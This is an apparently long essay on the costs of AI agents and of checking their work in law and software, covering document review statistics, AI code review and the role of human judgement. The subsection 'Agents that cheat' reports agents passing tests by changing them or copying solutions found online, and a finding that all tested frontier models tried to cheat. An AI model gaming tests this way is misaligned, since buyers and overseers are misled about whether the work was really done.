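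AI bills alone don't show whether firms get work that has been checked and accepted, because they include every attempt, used or not. *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a senior Uber executive saw no clear productivity gain to match the cost. An Nvidia vice-president said that computing for one team cost far more than its staff, but that team does AI research, so the computing may include experiments that no employee could do by hand.

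The best public figure for a very large agent project comes from Peter Steinberger, who created the AI agent OpenClaw. Running 100 agents on an open-source project for 30 days costs $300,000 to $1.3 million, depending on speed, according to The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*. That is $4 to $18 per agent per hour, well below the median developer's $65. But in an hour an agent may produce a week's worth of useful code or none.

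In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord used a better measure. He divided the cost of an agent's work by the time people need for the same tasks, using a METR chart on which a human engineer costs $120 an hour. At their cheapest, the models cost from 40 cents an hour (Grok 4) to $40 (OpenAI's o3). Costs rose steeply near the limit of what a model could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 reached $350 an hour on 90-minute tasks, where it failed half the time. Ord saw moderate evidence that the hourly cost of the most capable agents was rising.

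These dollar figures are probably too high. Ord suspects that METR overestimated the prices of OpenAI's models. His method also divides the spending limit for each task by the length of a task that the model completes half the time, and a limit high enough for the longest tasks will be well above what the model spends on a typical one. The models are also a year old. Still, Ord is right in his main warning that an agent may be able to do a task but not yet at a price worth paying.

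Prices could also rise. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) reports that AI companies have kept prices low to attract customers. It quotes the head of the AI company Writer, who predicts increases once the big developers go public. Buyers can partly protect themselves by using cheaper models for easier work. AT&T cut the cost of some advanced tasks by up to 56 percent this way, according to Blake.

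How much the price of computing matters depends on the cost of checking. The three-day programming task costs $1,570 if a developer does it, and an agent's attempt costs $100 or $32 in computing. If a developer has to check the agent's work, and this takes the same share of the time as in GDPval, checking costs about $424. If the agent succeeds half the time, and a developer does the task when it fails, the expected cost is about $1,310 with the expensive computing and $1,240 with the cheap. Using a developer from the start costs 1.2 or 1.3 times as much. But if the project already has tests that can reliably check each attempt for $10, the buyer can let the agent keep trying until it passes, for an expected $220 or $84. The developer then costs 7 or 19 times as much as the agent, and most of the money spent on the agent goes on computing.

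## Checking the work, and when it costs as much as doing it

In the three-day programming task, a reliable $10 test cut the expected cost from about $1,310 to $220, partly because the buyer could afford to keep asking for new attempts. Many tasks have no such test, and a better model doesn't automatically create one.

### What makes checking cheap

Checking work takes little effort when there is a clear standard for good work, mistakes show up quickly, someone can undo them, and a small sample is representative of the rest. Few tasks meet all four conditions.

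A function (a small piece of a program) that calculates sales tax is fairly easy to check. A developer can write down the right answer for several hundred orders, run the function on them in a second, and go back to the old version if the new one fails. But the tests may leave out a kind of order that the function gets wrong, perhaps a refund across a state line.

Anyone with access to a legal database can find out within a minute whether a cited case exists, which is partly why courts punish lawyers who cite invented ones. Finding out whether the case helps the client takes much longer, because the checker has to read it, compare its facts with the client's, and see whether later courts have followed it. Even then, two good lawyers may disagree.

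A contract clause can be even harder to check and correct. A clause that limits a supplier's liability might matter only if the product fails in eight years' time, and until then a bad clause seems to work as well as a good one. A lawyer can compare it with clauses that courts have upheld, but can't test how a future judge will rule on it. Once there is a dispute, the other side has no reason to agree to a correction. Checking a sample of clauses hardly helps either, since finding 99 sound ones is little evidence that the hundredth is sound.

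### The cost to automate and the cost to verify

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build an economic model on these differences. It has two costs for each task. The cost to automate falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify, their term for the cost of checking, moves much more slowly:

cost to verify = w × t / S

Here w is the expert's wage, t is the time it takes to find out whether the work is good, and S is the expert's experience. A programming error may show up in milliseconds, while a bad investment can take years. Experience lowers the cost of checking because experts can foresee some problems without waiting for them. But if experts' pay rises faster than their experience, hiring a more experienced one makes checking more expensive.

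In the model, a firm automates a task when the cost to automate is below the wage, and it can afford to check the work when the cost to verify is below its checking budget. These two conditions give four zones, illustrated here with examples from law and software.

| | Checking is affordable | Checking costs too much |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone: a tax function with good tests | Runaway risk zone: long contracts whose flaws appear only in a dispute |
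| Expensive to automate | Human artisan zone: repairing an old, undocumented system that visibly works or doesn't | Pure tacit zone: advice on whether to trust a business partner |

The runaway risk zone matters most for the cost argument, because firms may automate there anyway. A firm keeps all the savings from skipping a check but may pay for only part of the harm. Suppose a $100 check would prevent $400 of expected harm, and the firm would pay for a tenth of that harm. By skipping the check, the firm gains $60 on average, while its clients and others lose $360. Checking is worth the money to the firm only if it bears at least a quarter of the harm. Catalini and colleagues conclude that firms' spending on checking will collapse when nobody makes them pay for failures.

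This incentive is real, but it is less certain that human time will keep limiting the amount of checking. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026), a press release about the work, describes the time a person needs for checking as "fixed by biology". In the model itself, however, better tools can shorten t and training can raise S. Catalini and colleagues also count any check that becomes fully measurable, such as passing a test, as production rather than checking. The human limit is therefore partly true by definition, because a check no longer counts as checking once a machine can do it. The $10 test lowers the buyer's bill under either label. The model has no data on the important question of how much checking will be left for people.

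The formula also combines the cost of checking with the cost of a longer wait for a dispute, which a buyer should keep separate. Reading the liability clause takes an hour whether the dispute comes in one year or in eight. The longer wait adds risk because someone is responsible for any undetected error until then. That risk belongs under expected losses in the formula for the cost of accepted work, and an insurer could carry it without employing more people to read contracts.

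### How lawyers check documents they never read

In document review for lawsuits, people can check a great deal of machine work in little time. Each side in an American lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other, and a large company may have to search millions of emails. Lawyers used to read them one by one, but with technology-assisted review they read only a small part.

A lawyer first labels some documents as relevant or irrelevant. Software then learns which words and other features distinguish the two groups, and scores every unread document. Reviewers read the highest-scoring documents next, and their labels improve the scores. They stop when relevant documents become rare, and discard the rest unread.

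Two measures show how well this worked. Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the review found, and precision is the share of the documents it selected that are relevant. Recall is harder to measure, because nobody knows how many relevant documents are in the discarded pile. Lawyers estimate that number by reading a random sample of the pile, a check they call an elusion test.

Suppose reviewers have found 4,000 relevant documents and discarded 100,000. A lawyer reads a random sample of 1,000 discarded documents and finds three relevant ones. That is 0.3 percent, so the discarded documents probably include about 300 relevant ones. The review has then found 4,000 of about 4,300 relevant documents, a recall of about 93 percent.

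Three missed documents is a small count, and chance could have changed it. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 60 to 870 missed documents in the whole pile, or a recall of 82 to 98 percent. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, from ACEDS, an association of specialists in this work, gets 83 to 99 percent in a similar example and considers that precise enough to defend in court. At a minute per document, reading the sample takes about 17 hours, compared with about 1,670 for the whole pile.

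The test is much weaker when relevant documents are very rare. If the pile held a million documents, finding no relevant ones in a sample of 1,000 would still be consistent with having missed about 3,000, and recall could be as low as 57 percent.

ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that sampling only the discarded pile can also overestimate recall, because reviewers may have wrongly rejected some of the documents they labelled. It recommends sampling those documents too. Someone who knows that a sampled document comes from the discarded pile will also expect it to be irrelevant. *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) warns that recall estimates are valid only with independent assessments, which litigants seldom obtain, and proposes mixing blind assessments into the review itself.

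Courts have accepted both the method and the test. According to Grossman and Cormack's *Selected Court Citations*, federal judge Andrew Peck wrote in 2012 that a review method should achieve higher recall and precision than the alternative, at a cost proportionate to the value of the case. e-Discovery Team's *Elusion Random Sample Test Ordered Under Rule 26(g)* reports that in a later case, *City of Rockford*, the court required an elusion test even though the parties had agreed to search by keyword.

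### Assisted review against manual review

Judge Peck cited *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011), which compared assisted and manual review of 836,165 emails and attachments from the energy company Enron. On five requests for documents, the assisted teams averaged 76.7 percent recall and 84.7 percent precision, compared with 59.3 and 31.7 percent for manual review. The assisted teams read only 1.9 percent of the collection on average. The difference in recall could be due to chance, but the difference in precision is far too large for that.

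Grossman and Cormack chose two of eleven teams because they thought they were the most likely to beat manual review, and one was from Cormack's own university. Their result shows what good assisted review can do, and an average team may do worse. But it is also strong evidence that careful human reading is a poor standard for judging other methods. They examined 211 relevant documents that professional reviewers had missed, and judged 65 percent of the misses to be plain mistakes. For example, a reviewer looking for evidence of document destruction had rejected an email whose writer planned to be "shredding" until 11 a.m.

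Language models haven't clearly improved on the older software. In 2026 the law firm Redgrave reported that a generative AI tool achieved 88 percent recall on documents from opioid litigation, compared with 64 percent for older machine learning. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) found this comparison unfair because the older method's score counted only documents that junior lawyers had also approved, while the AI tool's score counted everything it selected. When both needed the lawyers' approval, the older method achieved 64 percent and the AI tool 59.5 percent. Without that requirement, they achieved 97 and 88 percent, though the older method would then probably have needed too much human reading to be practical.

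Cormack and Grossman's explanation for the low scores is convincing, although they helped develop methods that compete with the AI tool and reanalysed only one case. An expert's labels set the standard, and the junior lawyers rejected 34 percent of the documents that the expert considered relevant. No method that needed the junior lawyers' approval could have achieved recall much above 64 percent. Recall always depends on whose judgement counts as correct, and more sampling can't settle that.

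Even so, the cost argument largely succeeds for document review. The work consists of thousands of similar decisions, a missed email usually does little harm, and lawyers can go back through the discarded documents if the sample contains too many relevant ones. But recall counts every relevant document equally, so a review with 93 percent recall may still miss the one email that would have decided the case. A client who needs a single brief can't rely on averages.

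### Code that passes its tests

Software tests cover only part of what makes code acceptable. METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 evaluated an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' maintainers had taken 1.3 hours per task on average. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests, which the agent couldn't see, 38 percent of the time.

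METR then read 15 of the agent's submissions and judged that none was ready to become part of the project. Four had passed all the tests but still needed an average of 26 minutes of repair, about a third of the time a person needed for the original task. None of the four included adequate tests of its own, and three had poor documentation.

METR estimated that repairs would take 42 minutes on average across all 15, so the agent would have saved time only if finding the problems took less than about 36 minutes. These are rough estimates by METR's staff, and the projects have stricter standards than most software. METR also used a simple agent and a model that is now long out of date. GPT-6 Astra has since scored just over half on FrontierCode, which has a similar standard. The tasks differ, so the two results don't show exactly how much models have improved, but the objection that AI code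 passes tests and is never good enough to use is no longer sound.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when a whole company relies on such code. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double each engineer's output within a year. Output meant the number of pull requests, or proposed changes to the code, that were merged into the product. The study covered 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. The typical pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces.

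He and colleagues can confidently link only part of this increase to the developers' own use of AI. Their main estimate for that part is a 1.46-fold gain. The rest of the increase came in early 2026 for everyone at once. The company was an unusually favourable place for AI, with unlimited budgets for AI coding tools and a lot of new code. In code collections started before 2022, the gain from adopting AI was only about 12 percent and could have been due to chance.

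The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Because the total also grew, roughly nine times as many pull requests had no human review.

Yet the share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid, didn't rise. This is encouraging for the cost argument, because the company got far more code with much less human checking per change, and nothing obviously broke. But a revert requires somebody to notice the fault and decide to undo the whole change. He and colleagues warn that reverts miss many defects and service failures, as well as code that will be hard to maintain. The flat revert rate could mean that the AI reviewers catch most of what people used to catch, or that the faults haven't surfaced yet.

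### Accepting machine work too easily

Reviewers on other projects are under the same pressure. In a survey of 239 people for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8 percent said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. A busy reviewer may approve work without reading it properly.

He and colleagues found some signs of this. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer may read the code closely and find nothing to say, so silent approval doesn't prove carelessness. Among pull requests by the same developer in the same month, AI-written ones received about 9 percent more human comments after adjusting for size.

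The evidence from open-source projects is also mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most AI-assisted pull requests closed without an explicit review, and that newcomers to the code got approval faster than core members. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in the projects it examined, people reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so it may come mostly from a few people who submit a lot of AI code.

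Better models could make careless checking more common. Grossman and Cormack cite an experiment on visual search in which people missed far more targets when the targets were rare, and something similar may happen to people who check nearly perfect work. Suppose a model makes a serious mistake in 20 percent of tasks and the checker catches nine in ten, so that 2 percent of the accepted work contains a mistake. A newer model makes serious mistakes in only 2 percent of tasks, but the bored checker now catches only half of them, so 1 percent of the accepted work contains a mistake. A tenfold drop in the model's mistakes has only halved the mistakes in the accepted work. A firm can test for this by slipping known mistakes into the work and counting how many its checkers catch.

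### Agents that cheat

Automatic tests avoid the mistakes that bored human reviewers make, but an agent can sometimes pass them without doing the work, for example by changing the test or finding the answer somewhere. METR excluded several runs from its study because the agent had found the maintainers' own solution online. NIST, the American standards agency, calls this "solution contamination".

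All the leading models that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested on cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI counts an agent as cheating if it does something the rules prohibit or something outside the scope of the task. AISI used another AI model to look for cheating and treats its counts as minimums, because that model may have missed some.

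Even a little cheating matters when a buyer reruns an agent until its work passes a test. Suppose an agent honestly solves a task in half of its attempts, cheats in 4 percent, and always passes the test when it cheats. About 7 percent of the passing work will be fake. On a harder task that the agent honestly solves in only 10 percent of its attempts, the share rises to 29 percent. If the agent cheats in only 1 percent of its attempts, the share is about 2 percent on the easier task and 9 percent on the harder one. Cheap tests are therefore least reliable on the hardest tasks, where buyers most want many attempts.

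### When AI can check AI

A second model can check all of the first one's work at little cost, but it catches few mistakes if it tends to make the same ones. Suppose the first model makes a serious mistake in 10 percent of tasks. If the second model misses one in ten of those, 1 percent of the work is still wrong. If it misses eight in ten because it tends to make the same mistakes, 8 percent is still wrong, and the buyer may wrongly believe the work has been properly checked. Catalini and colleagues expect shared errors to do great damage in this way, but they assume a large effect and don't measure it, so their paper can't show how well AI review worked at the company that He and colleagues studied.

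A check is more reliable when it uses information the first model didn't produce. For example, software can look up every citation in a court database, which the model's mistakes don't affect. Tests also work better when someone other than the agent writes them and the agent can't see or change them. If an agent misreads how a payroll program should round wages and also writes the tests, the tests will probably contain the same error, and the program will pass.

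Formal proof gives the strongest protection. A developer states in precise mathematical terms what a program must do, and an AI writes the program together with a proof that it does so. A proof checker, such as Lean, then verifies every step by fixed rules. The checker rejects wrong proofs, so it doesn't matter how unreliable the AI is or how many attempts it needed. No person has to follow the proof, so this is an exception to the idea that human time limits checking.

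A person still has to check that the mathematical statement describes what the client wants. If it leaves out overtime, the program can be provably correct and still pay people the wrong wages. Most legal work can't be checked this way, because no fixed rules determine whether a judge will find an argument persuasive.

When work can't be proven correct, a buyer can have AI check all of it and pay a person to recheck a random sample, much as lawyers recheck a sample of the documents discarded during review. This shows whether the AI misses common mistakes, but a small sample can easily contain no rare ones.

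## Which parts of the work need judgement, and whether machines can supply it

Before an AI can prove that a payroll program is correct, someone has to decide whether the program should handle overtime. People who doubt that machines will replace lawyers and engineers often say that such decisions need judgement. "Judgement" can mean at least three different things, and better AI affects each differently.

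### Three things called judgement

Suppose a supplier sues a company for $200,000 and offers to settle for $90,000. The company's lawyer expects a trial to cost another $30,000 in fees and puts the chance of losing at 40 percent. Fighting would cost 0.4 × $200,000 + $30,000 on average, or $110,000, so settling is $20,000 cheaper. The break-even point is a 30 percent chance of losing. If the chance is 25 percent, fighting costs $80,000 on average and the company would do better to refuse the offer.

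Estimating the chance of losing a lawsuit means working out what is true or likely. Choosing between conflicting aims is a separate problem. A company that would go bankrupt if it had to pay $230,000 might settle even with a 20 percent chance of losing. Another might fight despite a 40 percent chance because it fears that paying would invite more lawsuits. A better estimate of the odds wouldn't show that either company is wrong. Somebody also needs the authority to decide. American lawyers advise on settlements, but the client decides whether to accept one.

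Software design involves the same three things. Suppose an online shop checks its stock with a warehouse before it confirms an order, and the connection fails for ten hours a year. A developer can make the shop refuse orders during a failure, or accept them and later cancel any it can't fill. If the shop gets 50 orders an hour and 2 percent of them are for sold-out goods, refusing loses 500 orders a year and accepting leads to ten cancellations.

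Given those estimates, the choice is easy for a shoe shop. But pharmacy customers who think their insulin is on its way may stop looking for it elsewhere, so ten cancelled orders could be worse than 500 refused ones. The pharmacy's owner has to weigh lost sales against that danger, or let the developer do it.

### Knowledge that people can't put into words

The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in 1966 that people know more than they can tell. A lawyer may sense that a witness is hiding something without being able to explain why. In 2014 the economist David Autor used this observation to explain the limits of automation. Programmers had to write down every step a computer took, so they couldn't automate a task that nobody could describe. That helps explain why computers took over much more clerical work than work that depends on conversation.

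Software that learns from examples avoids much of this problem. Remus and Levy (2017), in *Can Robots Be Lawyers?*, explain how it can predict a judge's decisions. A programmer records the facts of the judge's past cases, such as whether there was a written contract. The software finds the weights for these facts that best reproduce the past decisions, then applies them to a new case. The judge doesn't have to explain the decisions, and may not realise that they follow a pattern.

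Remus and Levy point out that software can predict decisions from past cases only if those decisions follow a pattern. If a judge decides the same facts differently from one month to the next, no set of weights will fit, though a human lawyer couldn't predict that judge either. New cases also have to resemble the old ones. Software trained only on cases brought by women may go wrong when a man sues. This is less of a problem for language models, which learn from a very wide range of text before they are given a legal task.

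Polanyi's point is therefore a much weaker objection to automation than it used to be. It now matters less whether experts can describe what they know than whether there are recorded examples of them using it. Thousands of published decisions show how courts read liability clauses, but there may be no record of how a particular opposing lawyer behaves when a negotiation goes badly, even if a partner at the firm knows this well. The firm could start to build such a record by recording its meetings, although a model trained on the recordings would also learn the partner's mistakes.

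### A forecast from 2017

Remus and Levy also estimated how much of lawyers' work computers could take over. They used law firms' invoices to corporate clients from 2012 to early 2015, which came to $2.31 billion for 2014 alone. They sorted the invoiced hours into 13 kinds of task and judged whether automation would have a strong effect on each (which they took to mean 85 percent fewer hours), a moderate one (19 percent) or a light one (5 percent).

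The table shows nine of the tasks, with their share of hours at firms with more than 1,000 lawyers. The last column compares the forecast with what AI can do now.

| Task | Share of hours | Effect expected in 2017 | Has AI entered since? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal analysis and strategy | 28.5% | Moderate | Partly: models analyse well-specified problems but can miss issues hidden in a client's records |
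| Court appearances and preparation | 13.9% | Light | In preparation only |
| Legal writing | 11.4% | Light | Yes: models draft memos, complaints and briefs |
| Advising clients | 9.3% | Light | Partly: models answer legal questions but may not know the client's situation |
| Fact investigation | 9.2% | Light | Partly: agents search files, but people still do most interviews |
| Document drafting | 5.0% | Moderate | Yes: models draft contracts |
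| Document review | 4.1% | Strong | Yes, and older software had already entered by 2017 |
| Negotiation | 3.0% | Light | Little evidence so far |
| Legal research | 0.5% | Moderate | Yes: AI products outscored lawyers in a 2025 test |

The figure for legal research is probably too low. One person told Remus and Levy that clients dislike paying for research, so firms may bill it under another heading.

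Remus and Levy estimated that lawyers' hours would fall by 13 percent if firms adopted all the technology at once. They thought adoption over five years was more realistic, which would reduce hours by about 2.5 percent a year. Both estimates assume that the amount of legal work stays the same. They are also rough, because they rely on a 19 percent figure from a case study of a bank and a 5 percent figure from a study of electronic medical records.

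Remus and Levy were most clearly wrong about legal writing. They thought computers couldn't use precedent, because the same case can support opposite positions, and because the facts determine which law applies while the law determines which facts matter. These are good reasons why briefs are hard to write, but models now write them. If automation cut the hours for legal writing by 85 percent instead of 5, the overall reduction in lawyers' hours would rise from 13 to about 22 percent. If it also cut the hours for legal analysis and strategy by 85 percent, the overall reduction would be about 41 percent. Remus and Levy did warn that their method could underestimate radical innovation.

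Remus and Levy were right that the tasks that are hard for machines aren't always the ones firms give to senior lawyers. Lawyers in their first two years spent 13.9 percent of their billed hours on fact investigation, compared with 6.7 percent for partners. Remus and Levy expected little automation of fact investigation because it involves unscripted conversation. A firm therefore can't assume that AI will automate junior lawyers' tasks but not partners'.

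Remus and Levy gave several reasons why advising clients would be hard to automate, some of which are stronger today than others. Lawyers have to predict things besides court decisions, such as how an opponent will react to a settlement offer. Models can get better at this kind of estimation. Lawyers also have to understand what the client is trying to achieve, and sometimes argue against it. And some clients want a lawyer's assurance so that they can reassure other people or later say in their defence that they followed legal advice. A more accurate model wouldn't necessarily meet either need.

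### Working out what the client needs

Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, wrote about the limits of programming tools in his 1986 essay *No Silver Bullet*. He divided the difficulty of software into two parts. The essential part is working out exactly what a program must do and how its pieces fit together. The accidental part comes from the tools, such as the trouble of expressing a design in an awkward programming language.

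If accidental difficulties take up half of a developer's time, a tool that removes them can at most double the developer's output. A tenfold gain is possible only if they take up at least 90 percent of the time. Brooks thought that earlier tools had already removed most accidental difficulties, so he expected no single invention to bring a tenfold improvement within a decade.

Brooks's arithmetic still applies to any tool that only turns a finished design into code. But AI models can also propose designs, find contradictions in a list of requirements and ask customers what they want. Brooks's division implies that a tool must help with the essential part of the work to make a very large difference, but not that people will always do that part.

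Patwardhan and colleagues tested a small part of this by shortening the instructions for the GDPval tasks to an average of 42 percent of their original length. The short versions left out details such as where to find data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on them and had particular trouble working out the missing context. The test used an earlier version of the tasks, so the scores aren't comparable with GDPval's main results.

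This is evidence that models depended on someone else to define the task, but it comes from one model in 2025. GPT-5 also couldn't ask questions, whereas a lawyer or developer who received less than half of the instructions would phone the client.

In a study that Microsoft published in October 2026, the AI could ask for more information about a case. The study used a method from an earlier paper, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, which turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. A doctor or an AI starts with a short summary of the case and has to request everything else, including test results. A second AI model holds the full record and reveals a finding only when explicitly asked for it. The score depends on both the accuracy of the diagnosis and the cost of the visits and tests, so ordering everything is penalised.

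Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has AI models simulate a panel of doctors who suggest possible diagnoses and choose the next question or test. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), it reached the right diagnosis in 83 percent of the very hard cases, compared with 36 percent for generalist doctors with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and the doctors 47 percent.

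The comparison on the hardest cases is somewhat unfair to doctors. Сизов notes in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (2026) that the doctors worked alone, whereas hospitals usually give such cases to specialists or teams. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the study was also a simulation and didn't establish whether patients would do better.

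Even so, it is strong evidence that AI can do more than answer questions somebody else has carefully prepared. Much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, and Сизов reports the best results with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. So the model that had struggled with shortened instructions did very well on a different kind of task when it could ask for what was missing.

Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes a separate study in which researchers at Harvard Medical School and a Boston hospital gave an OpenAI model a series of tests. These included actual emergency cases, from the first assessment to admission. The model matched and often outperformed doctors in both diagnosis and decisions about care.

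Legal clients are a less reliable source of information than Microsoft's simulated record, because they forget things, hide things, and sometimes don't have the information at all. *Fundamental Limits on Automation of Legal Reasoning* gives the example of a tool that tells people whether they receive enough support from a former spouse. The answer usually depends on the former spouse's income, which the user often doesn't know. A human lawyer starts with the same problem but may be able to get the figure from the other side.

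Every case in Microsoft's study had a diagnosis that counted as correct, so the study tested estimation, including the skill of finding the necessary information. No equivalent record exists of the correct settlement for a company that fears bankruptcy, or of the correct way for a pharmacy to handle a failed connection.

### When the rule doesn't settle the case

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated the limits of written rules with a rule that bans vehicles from a park. It clearly bans an ordinary car, but its wording doesn't settle whether it also bans roller skates or a toy car. Hart concluded that judges sometimes have to choose an answer because the rule doesn't determine one.

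*Fundamental Limits on Automation of Legal Reasoning* uses an ambulance to show how older legal software fails on a rule against vehicles in a park. The program checks only whether the object is a vehicle and whether it is in the park. Both are true of an ambulance that has come to help someone, so the program reports a violation. It has no way to detect that this result is strange. The user usually can't enter the type of vehicle either, because nobody thought to include a field for it. Such programs are therefore safer in areas of law that courts interpret strictly.

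According to the page, machine learning may not have the same limits. A current language model should have little trouble with the ambulance, because it can consider facts that nobody listed in advance and many legal texts discuss exceptions for emergencies. Lawyers who still use this example against AI are describing a limit of older software.

Electric scooters are a harder case. Suppose the town wanted its park to be quiet but also wanted people who can't walk far to enjoy it. A model can estimate how a court would rule on scooters and write a good argument for either side. But if no earlier decision settles the question, the judge has to decide how much quiet the town should give up for better access, and no amount of data makes one answer simply correct.

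So Hart's point still holds if AI improves, but it is a stronger argument against automating judges than against automating lawyers. A scooter company mostly wants to know how the judge will probably rule and how to improve its chances. Its lawyer has to predict the judge's decision and try to influence it, but doesn't make the decision.

### Prediction and what to do with it

The economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) use a similar distinction in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* to argue that AI will make human judgement more valuable. They separate prediction from "payoff judgement", which is knowing what to do once the prediction is made.

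Their example is a doctor with an AI tool for diagnosis. Suppose the right treatment is worth 100 points to the patient and the wrong one takes away 50. If the diagnosis is correct 70 percent of the time, treatment is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 50, or 55 points on average. At 90 percent it is worth 85. The better tool therefore adds 30 points if the doctor always knows which treatment suits the diagnosis. If the doctor knows this only half the time and otherwise does nothing, the better tool adds only 15.

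Agrawal and colleagues also describe "opportunity judgement", the ability to notice that something could be improved. In their model, a worker keeps improving a product until no new idea comes. A worker with an 80 percent chance of finding each further improvement makes four on average, while one with a 90 percent chance makes nine. If each improvement is worth $100, the second worker produces $500 more on average. A tool that raises the value of each improvement to $200 widens the gap to $1,000.

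They conclude that better tools can make full automation less likely. To automate a process, someone has to specify the necessary judgement in advance, and as the tools improve, a business loses more by not having a person who can respond to the unexpected.

This works if the tool supplies only prediction or labour. But a model that identifies improvements by itself could give both workers the same nine, closing the gap between them. Agrawal and colleagues recognise that generative AI supplies some of both kinds of judgement. Part of payoff judgement is ordinary factual knowledge. A model can learn which drug works against an infection, but the patient has to tell it how much risk of side effects they will accept for a faster recovery.

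Models can probably help a lot with choosing between aims, though they can't find a single correct choice. A model can prompt the company to state how large a loss it could survive, show what each option would mean, and identify conflicts in the company's answers. It can also follow a standing instruction, such as never to confirm an insulin order without checking the stock. A good lawyer still has an advantage with clients who don't know what they want or won't admit it, but there is little direct evidence of how large that advantage is. It also doesn't apply to every client, since a company that has settled fifty similar claims may know exactly what it wants.

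### Who gets to decide

People can give a model authority to make some decisions, but greater accuracy alone doesn't give it any. A shop owner can let an AI agent issue refunds of up to $50 without approval. The parties to a contract written as software can agree in advance to accept the program's result, although courts may refuse to enforce it if it is grossly unfair.

Where people keep the authority to decide, deciding may take them very little time. A director might spend half an hour reading a model's estimate and deciding to settle. The need for a human decision is therefore a poor reason to keep paying a lawyer for twenty hours of work, especially since the client usually has that authority. Rules on who may practise law can still require a lawyer's involvement, and one American case raised the question of whether those rules should cover work that needs no judgement.

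*Lola v. Skadden and the Automation of the Legal Profession* (Simon, Lindsay and colleagues, 2018) describes how a staffing agency hired David Lola, a lawyer, to review documents for the large law firm Skadden. Lola worked 45 to 55 hours a week for $25 an hour, with no higher rate for overtime. Federal law generally requires employers to pay one and a half times the normal rate for hours beyond 40 a week, but it exempts employees who are practising law. The overtime rate would have added $125 to Lola's pay for a 50-hour week.

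Lola sued, arguing that the work wasn't legal practice. According to the complaint, it consisted of searching documents for set terms, sorting them into categories the employers had chosen, and blacking out passages following detailed instructions. Software had already marked most of the documents. The employers replied that many lawyers do this kind of review in their first years at a firm. The trial court agreed and dismissed the case, noting that even writing a brief includes chores such as checking quotations.

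In 2015 a federal appeals court revived the lawsuit. It reasoned that a person who only does "tasks that could otherwise be performed entirely by a machine" isn't practising law. At that stage the court had to accept Lola's description of the work as true, so it didn't rule that document review is never legal practice. Reviewers often use judgement. In the opioid case, for example, junior lawyers rejected about a third of the documents that an expert considered relevant, which would be very unlikely if they could have made every decision just by following the instructions.

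Simon and colleagues expect the court's reasoning to shrink the practice of law as machines improve, and to move some of the work outside the profession's rules. Taken literally, the reasoning could eventually cover a routine brief that a model writes without help. But the case was about overtime pay, and a test that makes sense for wages may be a bad way to decide which clients need protection, because a defendant can lose a home over a bad brief whether or not a machine could have written it.

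## From separate tasks to whole jobs

David Lola's job, as the complaint described it, consisted entirely of sorting documents, so a machine that could sort them could do the whole job. But most lawyers and developers do many kinds of work that depend on each other, and AI may be excellent at some of them and poor at the rest.

Forecasters often list a job's tasks, judge which ones AI could speed up, and call that share the job's exposure to AI. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, cites a 2023 estimate that language models could affect at least half the tasks of roughly 19 percent of American workers. The estimate counted a task as exposed if AI could at least halve the time it took, so a job that is 80 percent exposed won't necessarily lose 80 percent of its hours. Adding up tasks this way assumes that automating one has no effect on the others. Remus and Levy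 made the same assumption when they estimated how much lawyers' hours would fall.

### Time saved on part of a job

Suppose AI makes 60 percent of a job ten times faster. In a 40-hour week, 24 hours of work shrink to 2.4, but the other 16 hours stay the same. The whole job now takes 18.4 hours, so it is only about 2.2 times faster. This is the general form of Brooks's arithmetic, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law:

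overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the work that gets faster and s is how many times faster it gets. Making that share a hundred times faster instead of ten raises the overall speed-up only from 2.2 to 2.5. If AI instead makes 90 percent of the job ten times faster, the overall speed-up is 5.3. A buyer should therefore care much more about how much of the job AI can do than how fast it does it.

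A cut from 40 hours to 18.4 is still very large. A firm with ten lawyers who all do this job could in principle manage with five. But a company with one in-house lawyer can't easily employ that lawyer for only 46 percent of the hours, especially if it needs someone to be available whenever a problem comes up.

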